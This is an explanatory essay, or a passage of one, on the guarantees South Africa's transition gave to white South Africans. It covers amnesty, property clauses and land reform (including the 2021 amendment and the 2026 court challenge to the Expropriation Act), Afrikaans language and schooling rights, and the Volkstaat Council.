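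The generals kept their posts at first. Georg Meiring, the last chief of the old defence force, became the first chief of the new one, serving under Joe Modise, a former commander of the ANC's armed wing. In early 1998 Meiring gave Mandela an intelligence report about an alleged plot to overthrow the government. A judicial inquiry found the report baseless, and Meiring retired early. Siphiwe Nyanda, a former chief of staff of the ANC's armed wing, succeeded him. The national police commissioner until 2000, George Fivaz, was also a white career officer.

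Keeping Meiring helped Mandela. Some retired officers were organising armed resistance on the white right, and serving soldiers were less likely to join them while their commander kept his post and their own ranks and pensions were secure. Four years later, Mandela could replace him without serious risk of a mutiny.

### A promise of amnesty without terms

Job security was of limited use to a police officer facing a murder trial. The closing text of the interim constitution, reproduced in the Peace Accords Matrix's *Citizenship Reform*, promised that "amnesty shall be granted" for offences linked to political objectives and committed during the conflicts of the past. Section 232(4) gave this text the same legal status as the rest of the constitution, so the promise bound Parliament.

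But the text left the most important questions to Parliament, which had to choose a cut-off date between October 1990 and December 1993 and decide on the "mechanisms, criteria and procedures" for amnesty. A general could read the promise as a pardon for everyone who had served the state, while an ANC legislator could point to the word "criteria" and insist that people had to earn amnesty. The ANC had already committed itself in November 1992 to an amnesty based on disclosure and justice.

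The ANC's reading prevailed after the election. In 1995 Parliament created the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, chaired by Archbishop Desmond Tutu, with a separate Amnesty Committee led by judges. An applicant had to show that his crime had a political objective and disclose all the relevant facts, but he did not have to apologise. The committee considered his motive, whether he had acted on orders, and whether the act was proportionate to its aim. People who had acted for personal gain or out of malice did not qualify.

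The committee held public hearings on amnesty applications for killings, torture and other gross violations, and victims and their families could oppose them there. A successful applicant could not be prosecuted or sued for the acts he had disclosed, and the state could not be sued for them either. Prosecutors could still charge anyone who was refused amnesty or never applied. The 3,500 police officers whose indemnities the cabinet had declared worthless in January 1995 had to decide whether to apply.

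The families of Steve Biko and other murdered activists challenged the law because it took away their right to go to court. The Constitutional Court rejected their case in July 1996. It relied on the closing text of the interim constitution, which promised amnesty, and reasoned that the transition might not have happened without that promise. It also thought that perpetrators would have little reason to tell the truth if doing so exposed them to punishment.

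The final constitution moved the cut-off date for amnesty to 10 May 1994, the day of Mandela's inauguration. Members of the white right and others who had used violence to try to stop the election could then apply.

### Who applied, and who received amnesty

The committee received just over 7,100 applications. The most widely quoted count, 849 grants and 5,392 refusals, dates from before the committee finished its work. By the end, nearly 1,200 people, about one applicant in six, had received amnesty for everything they had applied for.

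Most amnesty applicants were prisoners, many of them convicted of ordinary crimes, and the committee rejected most of their claims without a hearing. Fewer than 300 applicants had belonged to the old state's security forces, so the low overall success rate does not mean that the committee turned away most of them. Roughly a thousand applicants came from the ANC and its allies.

Most of the security-force applicants for amnesty were police officers, and two trials help to explain why. Eugene de Kock, who had commanded a police death squad, was convicted of murder in 1996 and gave evidence about his colleagues and superiors. Those he named had a strong reason to confess before prosecutors reached them. In October 1996, a court acquitted the former defence minister Magnus Malan and other senior military men of murder over a 1987 massacre, so soldiers could conclude that it was safer to say nothing.

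The committee also refused amnesty to the police officers involved in Biko's death and to the two men who had murdered the communist leader Chris Hani in 1993. In 1997 it granted amnesty to 37 ANC leaders who had accepted collective responsibility without describing specific crimes, but the High Court set the decision aside the following year.

Conditional amnesty depended on a real threat of prosecution for those who stayed silent, and the government largely failed to provide one. The commission passed about 300 cases to prosecutors, who took very few to court, so many officials who had never applied for amnesty escaped punishment without telling the truth. In one of the few prosecutions, the former police minister Adriaan Vlok and the former police commissioner Johan van der Merwe received suspended sentences in 2007 for trying to poison the cleric Frank Chikane. In 2025, after years of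 pressure from victims' families, President Ramaphosa appointed a judicial inquiry into whether political interference had blocked the cases.

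## Property and land

The interim constitution's guarantee to property owners had no expiry date, and the final constitution kept it in a changed form. After the last right to a cabinet seat lapsed on 30 April 1999, a white farmer could still go to court if the state took his land without fair payment. Both constitutions also gave people who had lost land under racial laws a right to claim it back, and the final one strengthened their position.

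### What section 28 promised

The first of three subsections in section 28 of the interim constitution gave every person the right to acquire and hold "rights in property" and, where the nature of those rights allowed it, to dispose of them. These rights can include a lease or a mortgage as well as ownership. Companies could also rely on the clause as far as its nature allowed, which mattered because they owned the mines, the banks and many of the farms. Black South Africans gained new rights from the clause, since apartheid law had barred them from owning land in most of the country.

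The second subsection allowed the state to deprive people of property rights only "in accordance with a law". Deprivation includes restrictions on use, such as a planning rule that stops an owner from building. Officials could not seize a house on their own authority, but this subsection did little to limit what Parliament could authorise.

The third subsection dealt with expropriation, in which the state takes the property for itself or for someone else. It had to have a public purpose and pay compensation. If the owner and the state could not agree on an amount, a court would decide what was "just and equitable". The court had to consider all relevant factors, and the clause named five:

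- the use of the property
- the history of its acquisition
- its market value
- the value of investments in it by those affected
- the interests of those affected

The interim constitution gave market value no priority over the other factors in setting compensation. The Association for Rural Advancement (2026), a land-rights organisation, points out in a court submission that the apartheid-era Expropriation Act of 1975 had favoured market value. On this point, the interim constitution therefore promised owners less than the old state's ordinary law had. A court could award much less to a farmer who had bought land cheaply after the police removed its black residents than to a neighbour who had paid full price.

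The words "for public purposes only" left a doubt that favoured owners. A road or a dam clearly serves a public purpose, but a court might have ruled that taking a farm from one private person to give it to another did not. *Does German Law Still Matter*, an article on foreign influences in South African property law, traces much of section 28 to the German constitution and calls the section a remarkable political compromise. It notes that the negotiators put the mandate for land reform outside the chapter on fundamental rights.

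### The right to claim land back

One part of that mandate did appear among the fundamental rights. Section 8(3)(b), in the equality clause, entitled people and communities to claim restitution if they had lost rights in land under a racially discriminatory law. Sections 121 to 123 set out the claims process.

Claims were against the state, not the present owner. Parliament had to pass an Act and choose a starting date no earlier than 19 June 1913, when the Natives Land Act barred Africans from buying land outside small reserves. A commission would investigate each claim and try to settle it. If that failed, a court could make one of three kinds of order:

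1. If the state held the land and certified that returning it was feasible, the court could order its return.
2. If a private owner held it, the court could order the state to buy or expropriate it. The state had to certify that this was feasible, and the court had to find it just and equitable. The owner would receive compensation under section 28.
3. If neither was feasible, or the claimant preferred something else, the court could order the state to provide other land, money or another remedy.

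An owner who lost a farm would therefore still receive compensation, at taxpayers' expense. The 1913 limit gave owners further protection, because colonists had already taken most of the land by conquest before then. The descendants of people who lost land in the nineteenth century had no restitution claim and would have to rely on a general redistribution programme, which the interim constitution did not require.

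### How section 25 changed the balance

The final constitution replaced section 28 with section 25, which is more than twice as long. Several changes helped land reform, but one helped owners.

| | Interim constitution, s. 28 | Final constitution, s. 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to acquire and hold property | Stated | Not stated |
| Deprivation | Only in accordance with a law | Only under a law of general application, and never arbitrary |
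| Grounds for expropriation | Public purposes only | Public purposes or the public interest, which includes land reform |
| Factors in compensation | Five, including the owner's investments | Five, including state subsidies and the purpose of the expropriation |
| Land reform | Restitution, in other sections | Restitution, secure tenure and a duty to widen access to land |

The ban on arbitrary deprivation gave owners some protection against Parliament. In 2002 the Constitutional Court used it to strike down a customs law that let the tax authorities seize a bank's vehicles to recover a customer's debt.

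Section 28 required courts setting compensation to consider what the people affected had invested in the property. Section 25 replaced this factor with what the state had invested. Apartheid governments had subsidised white farmers for decades, so a court could now deduct some of that help from the compensation. Under section 25(8), nothing in the clause may impede land and water reform to redress past racial discrimination, as long as any departure from the clause meets the constitution's general test for limiting rights.

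Some property owners asked the judges who reviewed the final text of the constitution in 1996 to reject it. They objected that it no longer stated a right to acquire, hold and dispose of property, and that it did not base compensation on market value. They also thought expropriation for land reform fell short of accepted standards.

The Constitutional Court rejected all these objections. The Constitutional Principles protected only "universally accepted" rights, so the judges surveyed treaties and foreign constitutions. They found that the two main United Nations human-rights covenants contain no general protection of property and that several recognised democracies have no property clause. The constitutions that do have one describe compensation in many ways, so no formula was universal and the Constitutional Assembly could choose its own. The judges added that section 25 implicitly protects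 the holding of property.

They also turned down a request to protect mineral rights. This mattered when a 2002 Act ended private ownership of those rights and made the state their custodian. A farmers' organisation sued for compensation and lost in 2013. The Constitutional Court held that the state had deprived the owners of their rights but had not acquired them, so there had been no expropriation.

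### Why the guarantee lasted

Property owners had taken a risk in 1993, because the Principles left the Constitutional Assembly free to write a much weaker clause or perhaps none at all. But once section 25 was in the bill of rights, Parliament could remove it only with the special majorities required to change any right in it. By contrast, Zimbabwe's 1980 constitution had protected landowners against compulsory purchase for only ten years.

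An NP minister's post was worth little unless he had the president's attention every week, while a property owner needed the government only to leave his title alone. If the government interfered, he could sue without the help of any political party. This kept the property clause useful to white South Africans after the NP had left the cabinet, lost most of its voters and disbanded.

The ANC left section 25 alone even between 2004 and 2009, when it could have amended the clause without other parties' votes.

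### An independent Reserve Bank

The independence of the South African Reserve Bank, the country's central bank, was a second lasting guarantee for people with savings. A government that controls its central bank can order it to create money to pay for public spending. The resulting inflation reduces the value of savings and fixed pensions without any expropriation, so a property clause does not protect against it.

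Under section 196 of the interim constitution, the Reserve Bank's main task was to protect the value of the currency "in the interest of balanced and sustainable economic growth". The bank was to act independently, subject only to an Act of Parliament, but had to consult the finance minister regularly. Section 224 of the final constitution keeps the bank independent, as Principle XXIX required, and adds that it must work "without fear, favour or prejudice". Parliament still defines the bank's powers by ordinary law.

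Mandela also kept the apartheid-era Reserve Bank governor, Chris Stals, who served until 1999. His successor, Tito Mboweni, had been an ANC cabinet minister, so the ANC gained influence through appointments. Since 2000, the government has set an inflation target, and the bank chooses interest rates to meet it.

Critics on the left of the ANC alliance object that the Reserve Bank's constitutional mandate puts stable prices ahead of jobs in a country where about a third of the workforce is unemployed. In 2017 the Public Protector, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, ordered Parliament to begin amending the constitution to change the bank's purpose. The High Court set her order aside within two months because she had no power to dictate a constitutional amendment.

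### How much land changed hands

In 1994 the ANC promised to redistribute 30% of white-owned farmland, about 24.6 million hectares, within five years. The government later moved the deadline to 2014 and then moved it again. By 2018 restitution and redistribution together had transferred about 8.4 million hectares, roughly a third of the target and a tenth of the farmland white owners held in 1994. Broader estimates put the share of farmland at between a fifth and a quarter because they also count private purchases by black buyers, land the state has bought and kept, and land for which claimants accepted cash.

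A government audit published in 2017 found that individuals owned 37 million hectares of farmland. White people, then about 8% of the population, owned 72% of it, while coloured people owned 15%, Indian people 5% and African people 4%. The 72% does not apply to all farmland, because the audit could not assign a race to land held by companies and trusts, which together owned more than individuals did.

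Restitution reached many people but transferred less land. Claimants lodged about 80,000 claims by the deadline at the end of 1998, most of them for urban land, and many accepted money instead of land. Parliament reopened the process in 2014, but the Constitutional Court struck down the new law in 2016 because Parliament had rushed the public hearings. By then people had lodged more than 160,000 further claims, which had to wait until the commission had dealt with the earlier ones.

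In the 1990s, the government adopted a "willing buyer, willing seller" policy for land redistribution. The state gave poor households small grants, at first R15,000 each, to buy land at an agreed price from owners who wanted to sell. One grant would not buy a farm, so dozens of families often pooled their money and then had to run a business together. Sellers decided which land came onto the market. Later the state bought farms itself and kept ownership, leasing them to black farmers.

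Section 25 of the constitution allowed the government to expropriate land that an owner refused to sell and to ask a court to set compensation below market value. It did not require the government's "willing buyer, willing seller" policy, under which the state bought land at market prices from owners who agreed to sell. The ANC resolved to abandon that policy in 2007, but the state still rarely expropriated land for redistribution.

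When courts did set compensation, they tended to stay close to market value. In one case, the Land Claims Court valued land awarded to a labour tenant named Msiza at R1.8 million and deducted R300,000 in the interests of justice. The Supreme Court of Appeal restored the full amount in 2017, and rulings like this gave little encouragement to officials who wanted to offer owners less than market value.

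The cost of land was still not the main obstacle to land reform. The Association for Rural Advancement blames small budgets, weak administration, confused policies and a lack of political will. Land reform has usually received less than 1% of the national budget. The association supports paying owners less, so it might have been expected to blame high prices, which gives its view some weight.

Courts can also enforce the duties that section 25 places on the state. In 2026 the Constitutional Court ruled against the Western Cape government and the City of Cape Town in a dispute over the sale of a former school in Sea Point, an expensive suburb. *What South Africa's Constitutional Court ruling on the Tafelberg property means for equitable access to land*, by Gumede, Hall and Subramany, explains that the judges confirmed a duty under section 25(5) to deliver equitable access to land. Both governments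 must now show the High Court how their housing plans will reverse segregation, according to allAfrica's *Huge Court Victory in Battle for Affordable Housing in Cape Town* (2026).

### Did the clause entrench stolen wealth?

Many South Africans think the settlement legalised theft. They argue that white people acquired most of the land through conquest and racial laws, and that the constitution then treated their titles as valid. The state must use public money, including taxes paid by the families who lost land, to buy the land back from those who benefited. People whose ancestors lost land before 1913 cannot claim restitution for it.

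*Justice in Just and Equitable Compensation* recounts court testimony by Steve Biko, the activist whom police killed in 1977. Biko said that some people owned things they had "immorally got". He foresaw that a government might one day tell them to give the property back in return for what the government thought it was worth. That would still be compensation, though perhaps well below market value. Section 25 allows something similar, except that a court makes the final decision on the amount.

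Defenders of the clause answer that there would have been no peaceful settlement without it. The NP, farmers and business owners had the means to obstruct a transfer of power that threatened their assets, and owners could have moved their money abroad. Banks lend against land, so farmers of any race would also find it harder to borrow if the state could take their land without compensation.

Maseko's *Property* quotes the Constitutional Court's view that apartheid's racist laws showed such "blatant disregard" for property rights that the new state had all the more reason to respect them. In the same passage, the judges said these rights had to be understood alongside the need to restore secure property to people who had lost it.

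The property clause plausibly helped secure the settlement, since the ANC conceded it to opponents who could still have stopped the transition. Its effect on investment is much harder to establish. The economy grew by about 5% a year in the mid-2000s and has barely grown since 2015, with the same clause in force throughout, so secure title was clearly not enough for investment, though it may have been necessary.

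The charge of entrenchment is fair for 1994, because existing owners kept their property unless the state found the money, officials and court time to change that. It is a less convincing explanation for the decades since, because ANC governments made so little use of the powers they had.

### The failed amendment of 2021

In December 2017 the ANC resolved to seek expropriation without compensation, partly under pressure from the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), a radical party that had made land its main cause. Two months later the National Assembly voted 241 to 83 to begin reviewing section 25.

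The resulting bill provided that compensation could be nil when the state expropriated land for land reform, in circumstances that an ordinary Act would set out. On 7 December 2021, 204 members voted for the bill and 145 against, leaving it 63 votes short of the 267 it needed.

The ANC and the EFF, the two largest parties that wanted to weaken Section 25, then had 230 and 44 seats, enough together to pass the bill in the National Assembly. But the EFF wanted the state to become custodian of all land, which the ANC would not accept. The EFF therefore voted against the bill, along with the parties that defended private property, and Section 25 survived.

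### The Expropriation Act

The ANC also pursued its aim through an ordinary law, which needed only a simple majority but had to comply with section 25 as it stood. Parliament passed the Expropriation Act in March 2024, before the present coalition took office, and President Ramaphosa signed it in January 2025.

Section 12(3) states that nil compensation "may be just and equitable" when the state expropriates land in the public interest. It gives four examples:

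- The owner is not using the land and holds it mainly to profit from a rise in its price.
- A state body received the land for nothing and neither uses it for its core functions nor is likely to need it for them.
- The owner has abandoned the land.
- The state has already put at least as much money into buying and improving the land as the land is now worth.

Section 12(4) also allows nil compensation when labour tenants win rights to land where they live. Labour tenants are families who worked for a farmer in return for a place to live and farm, often over several generations.

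Neither subsection makes nil compensation automatic. The decision-maker must consider all relevant circumstances, and an owner can dispute the amount in court. But the list of examples in section 12(3) is not exhaustive, so the Act does not rule out nil compensation for a working farm.

Within weeks, on 7 February 2025, US President Donald Trump signed an executive order that described the Act as a means of seizing Afrikaners' farmland without compensation. The order stopped American aid to South Africa and offered Afrikaners resettlement in the United States as refugees. The first group, 59 people, arrived in May. The order misdescribed the law, which does not mention Afrikaners or any other group and had not yet come into force. But white people own most private farmland, so any large programme of expropriation for land reform would affect them most.

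Even the Act's domestic opponents name different likely losers. The Institute of Race Relations' *IRR Legal challenges Expropriation Act* (2026) lists land speculators, municipalities with investment property, and black farmers who received land through the reform programme. These farmers are at risk because the state paid for much of their land.

### The court case of 2026

AfriForum, a campaigning organisation for Afrikaners, and the Institute of Race Relations' legal arm challenged the Expropriation Act in court. So did the DA, although it belongs to the governing coalition and in 2024 received the public works ministry, which is responsible for the Act. The DA calls the Act unconstitutional in its current form (Mafisa 2026, *'We will not accept a Bill that legalises land grabs'*). The Western Cape High Court combined three challenges and scheduled them for 3 to 7 August 2026 (Legal Resources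 Centre, *AFRA Defends the Constitutionality of the Expropriation Act in Landmark Court Challenge*). Three judges heard the arguments (Hawker 2026, *Unpacked*).

The main dispute is whether compensation can ever be zero. AfriForum argued that section 25 of the constitution does not provide for expropriation without compensation (Nemakonde, 2026, in *Expropriation Act case*). The state's lawyers replied that their opponents were relying on dictionary definitions to interpret the constitution (Nemakonde, 2026, in *Expropriation Act*).

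The Association for Rural Advancement, which joined the case in support of the Act, based its argument on the constitution's text. Section 25(3) makes the purpose of an expropriation relevant to the amount of compensation, and section 25(4) makes land reform a legitimate purpose. The association argues that the constitution already permits zero compensation if a court weighs all the factors and finds it just and equitable. The Act would then only identify cases where this might happen.

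If that argument is right, why did Parliament need section 12(3) at all? The most persuasive answer is that officials and judges have kept compensation close to market value even though section 25 does not require it, and a list of examples might make them more willing to depart from it. The Institute of Race Relations wants the court to decide whether the Act changes what owners can expect.

The two sides also disagree about labour tenants. AfriForum says that farmers let workers occupy and use land in return for their labour, and that nil compensation would undo this bargain. The association answers that AfriForum concedes in its own papers that black people often had no option but to accept such terms. It adds that a court could still award compensation where an arrangement had been fair.

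The association cites *Jahn v Germany* as a foreign precedent. In 2005, the European Court of Human Rights accepted in that case that Germany could take land without payment in the unique context of reunification. The case helps to show that compensation can be zero, but the comparison is weak for most farms because the German heirs had gained full ownership through a flawed law passed in 1990, in the last months of East Germany, whereas many South African owners bought their land at market prices.

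AfriForum's *Heads of Argument* (2026) asks the court to declare the Act invalid and suggests narrower corrections for some provisions. One would fix a drafting error that Ramaphosa has admitted, in which two subsections refer to a notice of expropriation instead of a notice of intention to expropriate.

No judgment had been reported by early December 2026. If the High Court strikes down any part of the Act, the Constitutional Court must confirm the order before it takes effect. Moonstone's *SCA's property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law* notes that the Act was still not in operation more than a year after Ramaphosa signed it, because he must first set a start date by proclamation. Until he does, the Expropriation Act of 1975 remains in force.

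## Afrikaans, schools and the promise of self-determination

The interim constitution made a firm promise about the status of Afrikaans and a more modest one about who ran the schools, but the promise about schools lasted longer. Whites who wanted their own territory, some of whom were preparing to fight for it, received only a council to study the idea and a promise to negotiate.

### A minimum status for Afrikaans

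Section 3 of the interim constitution made nine African languages official alongside Afrikaans and English, and called for conditions that would promote the equal use of all eleven. Section 3(2) also provided that existing language rights and the existing status of languages "shall not be diminished". Section 3(9)(f) applied the same principle to legislation and official policy at every level of government.

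Under these rules, the state could make the languages equal only by raising the status of the other nine. A department that published its forms in English and Afrikaans could add isiZulu, but it could not drop Afrikaans to make room. Adding languages without dropping any would have been expensive. Parliament could consider usage, practicality and expense when it regulated the languages of government, but only within the limits of section 3.

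The rule covered coloured people as well as white people, since about half of all Afrikaans speakers are coloured. It seems to have had little practical effect. In February 1996, while the rule was still in force, the public broadcaster sharply cut airtime for Afrikaans, which had shared the main television channel equally with English.

### Who ran the schools

Section 32 gave everyone the right to be taught in the language of their choice where this was "reasonably practicable", and to found schools based on a common culture, language or religion.

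More than a third of the members of Gauteng's provincial legislature sent a school bill to the Constitutional Court, partly because it banned language tests for admission. Mahomed (1996) held in *In re Gauteng School Education Bill of 1995* that communities could set up their own schools but could not require the state to provide them. In a separate opinion, Albie Sachs called Afrikaans "one of the cultural treasures of South African national life". He thought its future concerned the whole country, but he also pointed to the claims of other languages and the need to end unequal access to schools.

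For most white parents the existing public schools mattered more than the right to found new ones. In 1992 the NP government had turned most white state schools into state-aided schools, known as Model C, whose governing bodies set fees and controlled admissions. Section 247 protected the powers of these bodies, and of their counterparts at other schools, in three stages:

1. A government that wanted to change a governing body's powers had to negotiate with it in good faith.
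2. If they reached agreement, the government could make the change after giving reasonable notice.
3. If they did not, the government could still act, but anyone with an interest could challenge the change in court.

Universities had the same protection against the national government. Section 247 forced the government to hear these institutions' case and risk a lawsuit if it then ignored them, but it gave none of them a veto.

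The South African Schools Act took effect on 1 January 1997, five weeks before section 247 lapsed. It replaced the Model C system but let the governing body of every public school set the school's language policy, subject to the constitution, the Act and provincial law. This gave Black parents in a township the same power as white parents in a suburb. Afrikaans schools kept much of their control through an ordinary law that also served millions of other families, but a simple majority in Parliament could change it.

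### What the final constitution kept

The final constitution dropped the rule against diminishing existing language rights.

| | Interim constitution | Final constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Official languages | Eleven | Eleven at first; twelve since 2026 |
| Existing language rights and status | Not to be diminished | No such rule |
| Dealing with the government | In any official language a person chooses, where practicable | National and provincial governments must each use at least two official languages |
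| Schooling in a chosen language | Where reasonably practicable | In an official language, at public institutions, where reasonably practicable |
| Founding separate schools | Where practicable, without racial discrimination | Independent schools, at the founders' own expense, without racial discrimination |

Under section 6, the state must raise the status of the indigenous languages and treat all official languages equitably. According to the South African Government's text of the Constitution, a 2023 amendment added South African Sign Language as the twelfth official language, and a proclamation of June 2026 brought the amendment into effect.

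Section 29(2) also obliges the state to consider "all reasonable educational alternatives, including single medium institutions". The NP had wanted a right to single-medium schools, which teach in one language only, and the dispute was among the last that the parties settled in 1996. Under the compromise, the state need not choose such schools and must weigh equity, practicability and the need to redress past racial discrimination.

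During certification, an objector complained that the new text diluted the status of Afrikaans. The Constitutional Court answered that it had to compare the text with the Constitutional Principles, not with section 3 of the interim constitution. Principle XI protected the diversity of languages, not the status of any one of them. The Court added that Afrikaans was still official, and that giving other languages the same status did not diminish it.

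This was correct about official status, but section 3 had also protected existing rights. A government can satisfy the final constitution by using English and one other language, which need not be Afrikaans. Anyone who had relied on the word "diminished" in 1994 therefore lost that protection in 1997 and could not use the Principles to prevent this.

### The school at Ermelo

A case that began in Ermelo, a town in Mpumalanga province, established that section 29(2) contains a weaker version of the old rule. The town's high school taught only in Afrikaans, and in 2007 it had 685 pupils but room for 1,200. In *Head of Department*, the Constitutional Court's judgment, Moseneke (2009) compares it with other schools nearby, one of which had about 62 pupils per classroom.

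In January 2007, 113 pupils who wanted to learn in English had no school place. The Afrikaans school would admit them only if they accepted teaching in Afrikaans. The head of the provincial education department took the power over language from the school's governing body and gave it to a committee of local school principals, which introduced English within days without consulting the school's parents or staff.

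The Court held that the official had acted unlawfully. He could withdraw the governing body's power on reasonable grounds, but he could not give it to a committee under a provision meant for governing bodies that had stopped doing their job. The official's dislike of the school's policy did not mean that the governing body had "ceased to function", in Moseneke's words as quoted by the Mail & Guardian.

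But the Court also ordered the school to reconsider its policy. According to Legalbrief, the judges rejected the argument that a governing body need consider only its own pupils. The governing body also had to consider the surrounding community, the demand for places and the school's falling enrolment.

Moseneke's reading of section 29(2) shaped the later cases. Under it, the state must not take away or reduce the teaching a pupil already receives in an official language of their choice "without appropriate justification". The interim constitution had forbidden any reduction in existing rights, whereas this test allows one for a good enough reason.

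An Afrikaans school has a stronger case for refusing English-medium pupils when it is full. In 2018 the Gauteng education department tried to place 55 such pupils at Hoërskool Overvaal, an Afrikaans high school in Vereeniging. A High Court judge found that the school had no room for them, and the Constitutional Court dismissed the department's appeal, as Mitchley reports in *ConCourt dismisses Gauteng education department's appeal in Overvaal language case*.

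### Three universities

The same test produced different results at three universities that had decided to reduce or end teaching in Afrikaans.

The University of the Free State had taught parallel classes in English and Afrikaans. In practice this separated students by race, because the Afrikaans classes were mostly white and the English ones mostly black. The university decided to teach mainly in English, and AfriForum sued. In December 2017 a majority of the Constitutional Court sided with the university, holding that teaching in Afrikaans was not "reasonably practicable" if it led to racial segregation, even if the university could afford it. Three judges dissented because they thought the Court should have heard full argument before deciding.

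Stellenbosch University adopted a policy in 2016 that gave English priority but kept a good deal of teaching in Afrikaans. The Constitutional Court upheld it unanimously in a judgment by Cameron, with separate opinions by Mogoeng and Froneman (2019). The judges accepted that the earlier arrangements had excluded students who did not know Afrikaans, most of them black. Offering every course in both languages would have avoided this exclusion, but the university had shown that it would be very expensive.

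The University of South Africa (Unisa), a distance-learning university, lost its case over its decision to phase out Afrikaans. The Supreme Court of Appeal, relying on the Ermelo judgment, found that Unisa had not shown that continuing in both languages was impracticable. According to the law firm Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr's *Afrikaans*, the judges found its argument about resources unconvincing. The Constitutional Court agreed unanimously in Majiedt (2021), *Chairperson of the Council of UNISA v AfriForum NPC*, but suspended the order until 2023 to give the university time to prepare. The Free State's argument about segregated lecture halls could hardly have applied to Unisa, because its students study at home.

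Section 29(2) therefore protects Afrikaans teaching from removal without good reason, but universities that documented exclusion or segregation could show good reason. Laubscher, in *Language Rights, Transformation and the Constitution*, describes Afrikaans as "protected in principle, but increasingly marginalised". She adds that English dominates public life while the African languages remain underdeveloped, so the decline of Afrikaans has done little for the languages that section 6 was meant to promote.

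### The education act of 2024

The Basic Education Laws Amendment (BELA) Act shifted power from school governing bodies to provincial officials. According to the Mail & Guardian, section 5 requires a governing body to submit its language policy to the head of the provincial department for approval, and section 4 gives the department more control over admissions. The department head can also direct a school to teach in an additional language where practicable, after consulting those affected.

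Veriava, who writes on education law, says these sections bring the legislation into line with the Constitutional Court's rulings on school governance. The Ermelo judgment supports this reading, since it had already held that governing bodies must consider children outside the school. But the new approval requirement gives officials a say over every school's language policy, including schools where nobody has complained. AfriForum and the trade union Solidarity called the Act an attack on Afrikaans schools.

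The Act also divided the new coalition government. Siviwe Gwarube, the DA education minister, boycotted the ceremony at which President Ramaphosa signed the Act on 13 September 2024, according to SAPeople. Ramaphosa delayed sections 4 and 5 for 90 days so that the coalition parties could negotiate. Daily Maverick (2025) reports that he then brought the whole Act into force, although Gwarube had recommended postponement. She had less influence over the timing than the president, and NP ministers had been in a similar position in the 1990s.

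Gwarube later issued guidelines stating that governing bodies still control language and admissions policies, according to The Citizen. This is true in the sense that governing bodies still write the policies. In August 2026 she published draft regulations on other parts of the Act, including electronic voting for governing bodies, extra pay for teachers and a national education database (Pongweni, 2026, *Gwarube opens public comment on new Bela Act school regulations*). The Act was still not fully implemented in November (Scott, 2026, *Why hasn't Bela Act been fully implemented?*).

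The first court test came from Swartruggens, a small town in North West province. The provincial department placed 78 English-medium pupils at an Afrikaans school there during the December holidays. The school found out two days before the 2026 school year began, according to FEDSAS (2026), a federation of governing bodies that supported the school in court. The school had been willing to admit more pupils if the department provided teachers and classrooms.

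In April the High Court issued a temporary order. FEDSAS's *Interim interdict in Swartruggens case important for language and admissions* (2026) interprets the order as confirming that officials cannot change a school's language policy on their own. However, according to Briefly's *North West High Court Rules That English-Speaking Children Remain at Afrikaans-Only School*, the 78 pupils stayed because the judge thought it unfair to remove them. The order also required the department to provide staff and safe buildings.

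By August the department had missed every deadline, and the governing body applied to have it held in contempt. The court ordered the department's head to appear on 29 October and explain why he should not go to prison for 30 days or pay a fine (FEDSAS, 2026, *Court gives North-West Education Department five days*). The case shows how hard it is to enforce even a clear legal right against an unwilling administration. The main challenge to the pupils' placement was left for a later hearing.

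### Viljoen chooses the election

The white right did not accept control of schools as a substitute for a *volkstaat*. Constand Viljoen was important because of the men he might lead. As a former head of the defence force, he had the respect of many serving officers, and he believed he could mobilise tens of thousands of trained volunteers, many from part-time units manned by farmers.

In June 1993 about 3,000 white militants stormed the building where the parties were negotiating. The leading group was the Afrikaner Weerstandsbeweging (AWB), a paramilitary movement with neo-Nazi symbols. The police did not stop them, which gave the ANC reason to wonder what the security forces would do in a larger confrontation.

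Viljoen's twin brother Abraham, a theologian and an opponent of apartheid, helped arrange secret talks between the generals and the ANC. By the end of 1993 the two sides had a draft agreement, but hardliners in the Afrikaner Volksfront refused to sign it. They would not accept an election before they had their *volkstaat*.

The amendment that authorised a Volkstaat Council appeared on 3 March 1994. The next day Viljoen provisionally registered the Freedom Front for the election, but he did not yet commit to taking part.

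A week later Lucas Mangope, who ruled the homeland of Bophuthatswana, asked Viljoen for help. Mangope had refused to take part in the election and faced a popular revolt. Viljoen sent volunteers, but AWB members also came, uninvited, and fired on residents. The homeland's own soldiers turned against the white intruders, and a black policeman shot dead three wounded AWB men in front of journalists. Having seen what armed resistance might look like, Viljoen withdrew his men, broke with the hardliners and submitted a list of candidates.

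He had also failed to win over the army. In a widely repeated story, he told General Georg Meiring that the two of them could take the country in an afternoon. Meiring agreed but asked what they would do the next morning. A coup would have left a small minority trying to govern a hostile population while isolated internationally, so Viljoen's alternative to negotiating was much worse than his military strength suggested.

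### What the accord promised

Viljoen, Thabo Mbeki for the ANC and Roelf Meyer for the government signed the Accord on Afrikaner Self-Determination on 23 April. They agreed to discuss self-determination, including the idea of a *volkstaat*, without ruling out local, regional or other forms. Any outcome had to respect democracy, non-racialism and fundamental rights. The parties would measure support for the idea by the votes cast in the election, and they left open international mediation if they could not agree.

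The accord let Viljoen argue to his followers that votes for his party would count as evidence of support for a *volkstaat*, and that a boycott would provide none.

The amended interim constitution, which LegalB reproduces, already contained the legal basis for the Volkstaat Council. Under section 184A, the members of Parliament who supported a *volkstaat* elected the Council's 20 members, so the ANC majority could not fill it with opponents. But section 184B let the Council only study possible boundaries, powers and institutions and make recommendations.

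Principle XXXIV had three parts. The first left room for a cultural community's self-determination, in a territory or in another form. The second allowed the final constitution to provide for it if the community showed "substantial proven support". The third, the only binding part, required the final constitution to entrench any such territory that existed before the constitution was adopted.

This gave supporters of a *volkstaat* about two years to win permanent protection. They first had to get the territory established, which required a constitutional amendment and therefore the ANC's votes, but they never came close to doing so.

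### Counting support, and drawing a map

The Freedom Front won about 425,000 votes for the National Assembly and 640,000 for the provincial legislatures. Many of its supporters evidently preferred the NP in national government. By one estimate, the provincial figure represented 37% of Afrikaners, which met Principle XXXIV's requirement of substantial support within the community.

But these voters lived all over the country, among people who did not want a *volkstaat*. A Volkstaat Council could draw a large territory in which Afrikaners were a minority, or a small one that left most of them outside. It began work in June 1994 and made its final proposals on 31 March 1999:

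- An independent state might develop in the thinly populated north-west, starting from Orania, a private Afrikaner town founded in 1991. About 70,000 Afrikaners lived in this area.
- An Afrikaans-speaking region around Pretoria would contain about 390,000 Afrikaners and 139,000 other people.
- Several self-governing cantons in Mpumalanga would contain about 200,000 Afrikaners.
- Afrikaner councils without any territory would sit alongside the country's elected bodies.

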